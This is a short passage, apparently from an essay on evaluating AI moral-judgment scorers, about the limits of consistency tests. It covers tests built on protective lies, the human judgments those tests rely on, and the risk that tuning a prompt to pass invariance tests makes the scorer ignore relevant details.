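The last scorer passes all of these tests, yet it would rate a father's fraud as acceptable if he committed it to enrich his children. Another test could catch this, but only if someone thought to check for fraud. Each test can reveal only the type of fault its designer had in mind, and no list of tests covers every fault.

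The test with the protective lie also depends on a human judgment. It needs no label for each case, but someone has to decide that protective lies are less wrong than selfish ones. That decision works like a reference label for every pair of cases the team builds from it. Kant argued that lying is wrong even to protect someone from a murderer, so a scorer that applies his view strictly would fail the test without making a mistake.

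Kilov and colleagues acknowledge that a model which gave the same generic answer to every case would look perfectly stable in their test, so they recommend occasionally checking the quality of the answers on the same cases. This matters most when a team uses the tests to improve its scorer, because rewriting the prompt until irrelevant changes stop flipping verdicts may produce a scorer that also ignores relevant details. Tests in which the score should change reduce this risk, but only separate human-labelled cases can show whether the new prompt has made the verdicts more accurate.
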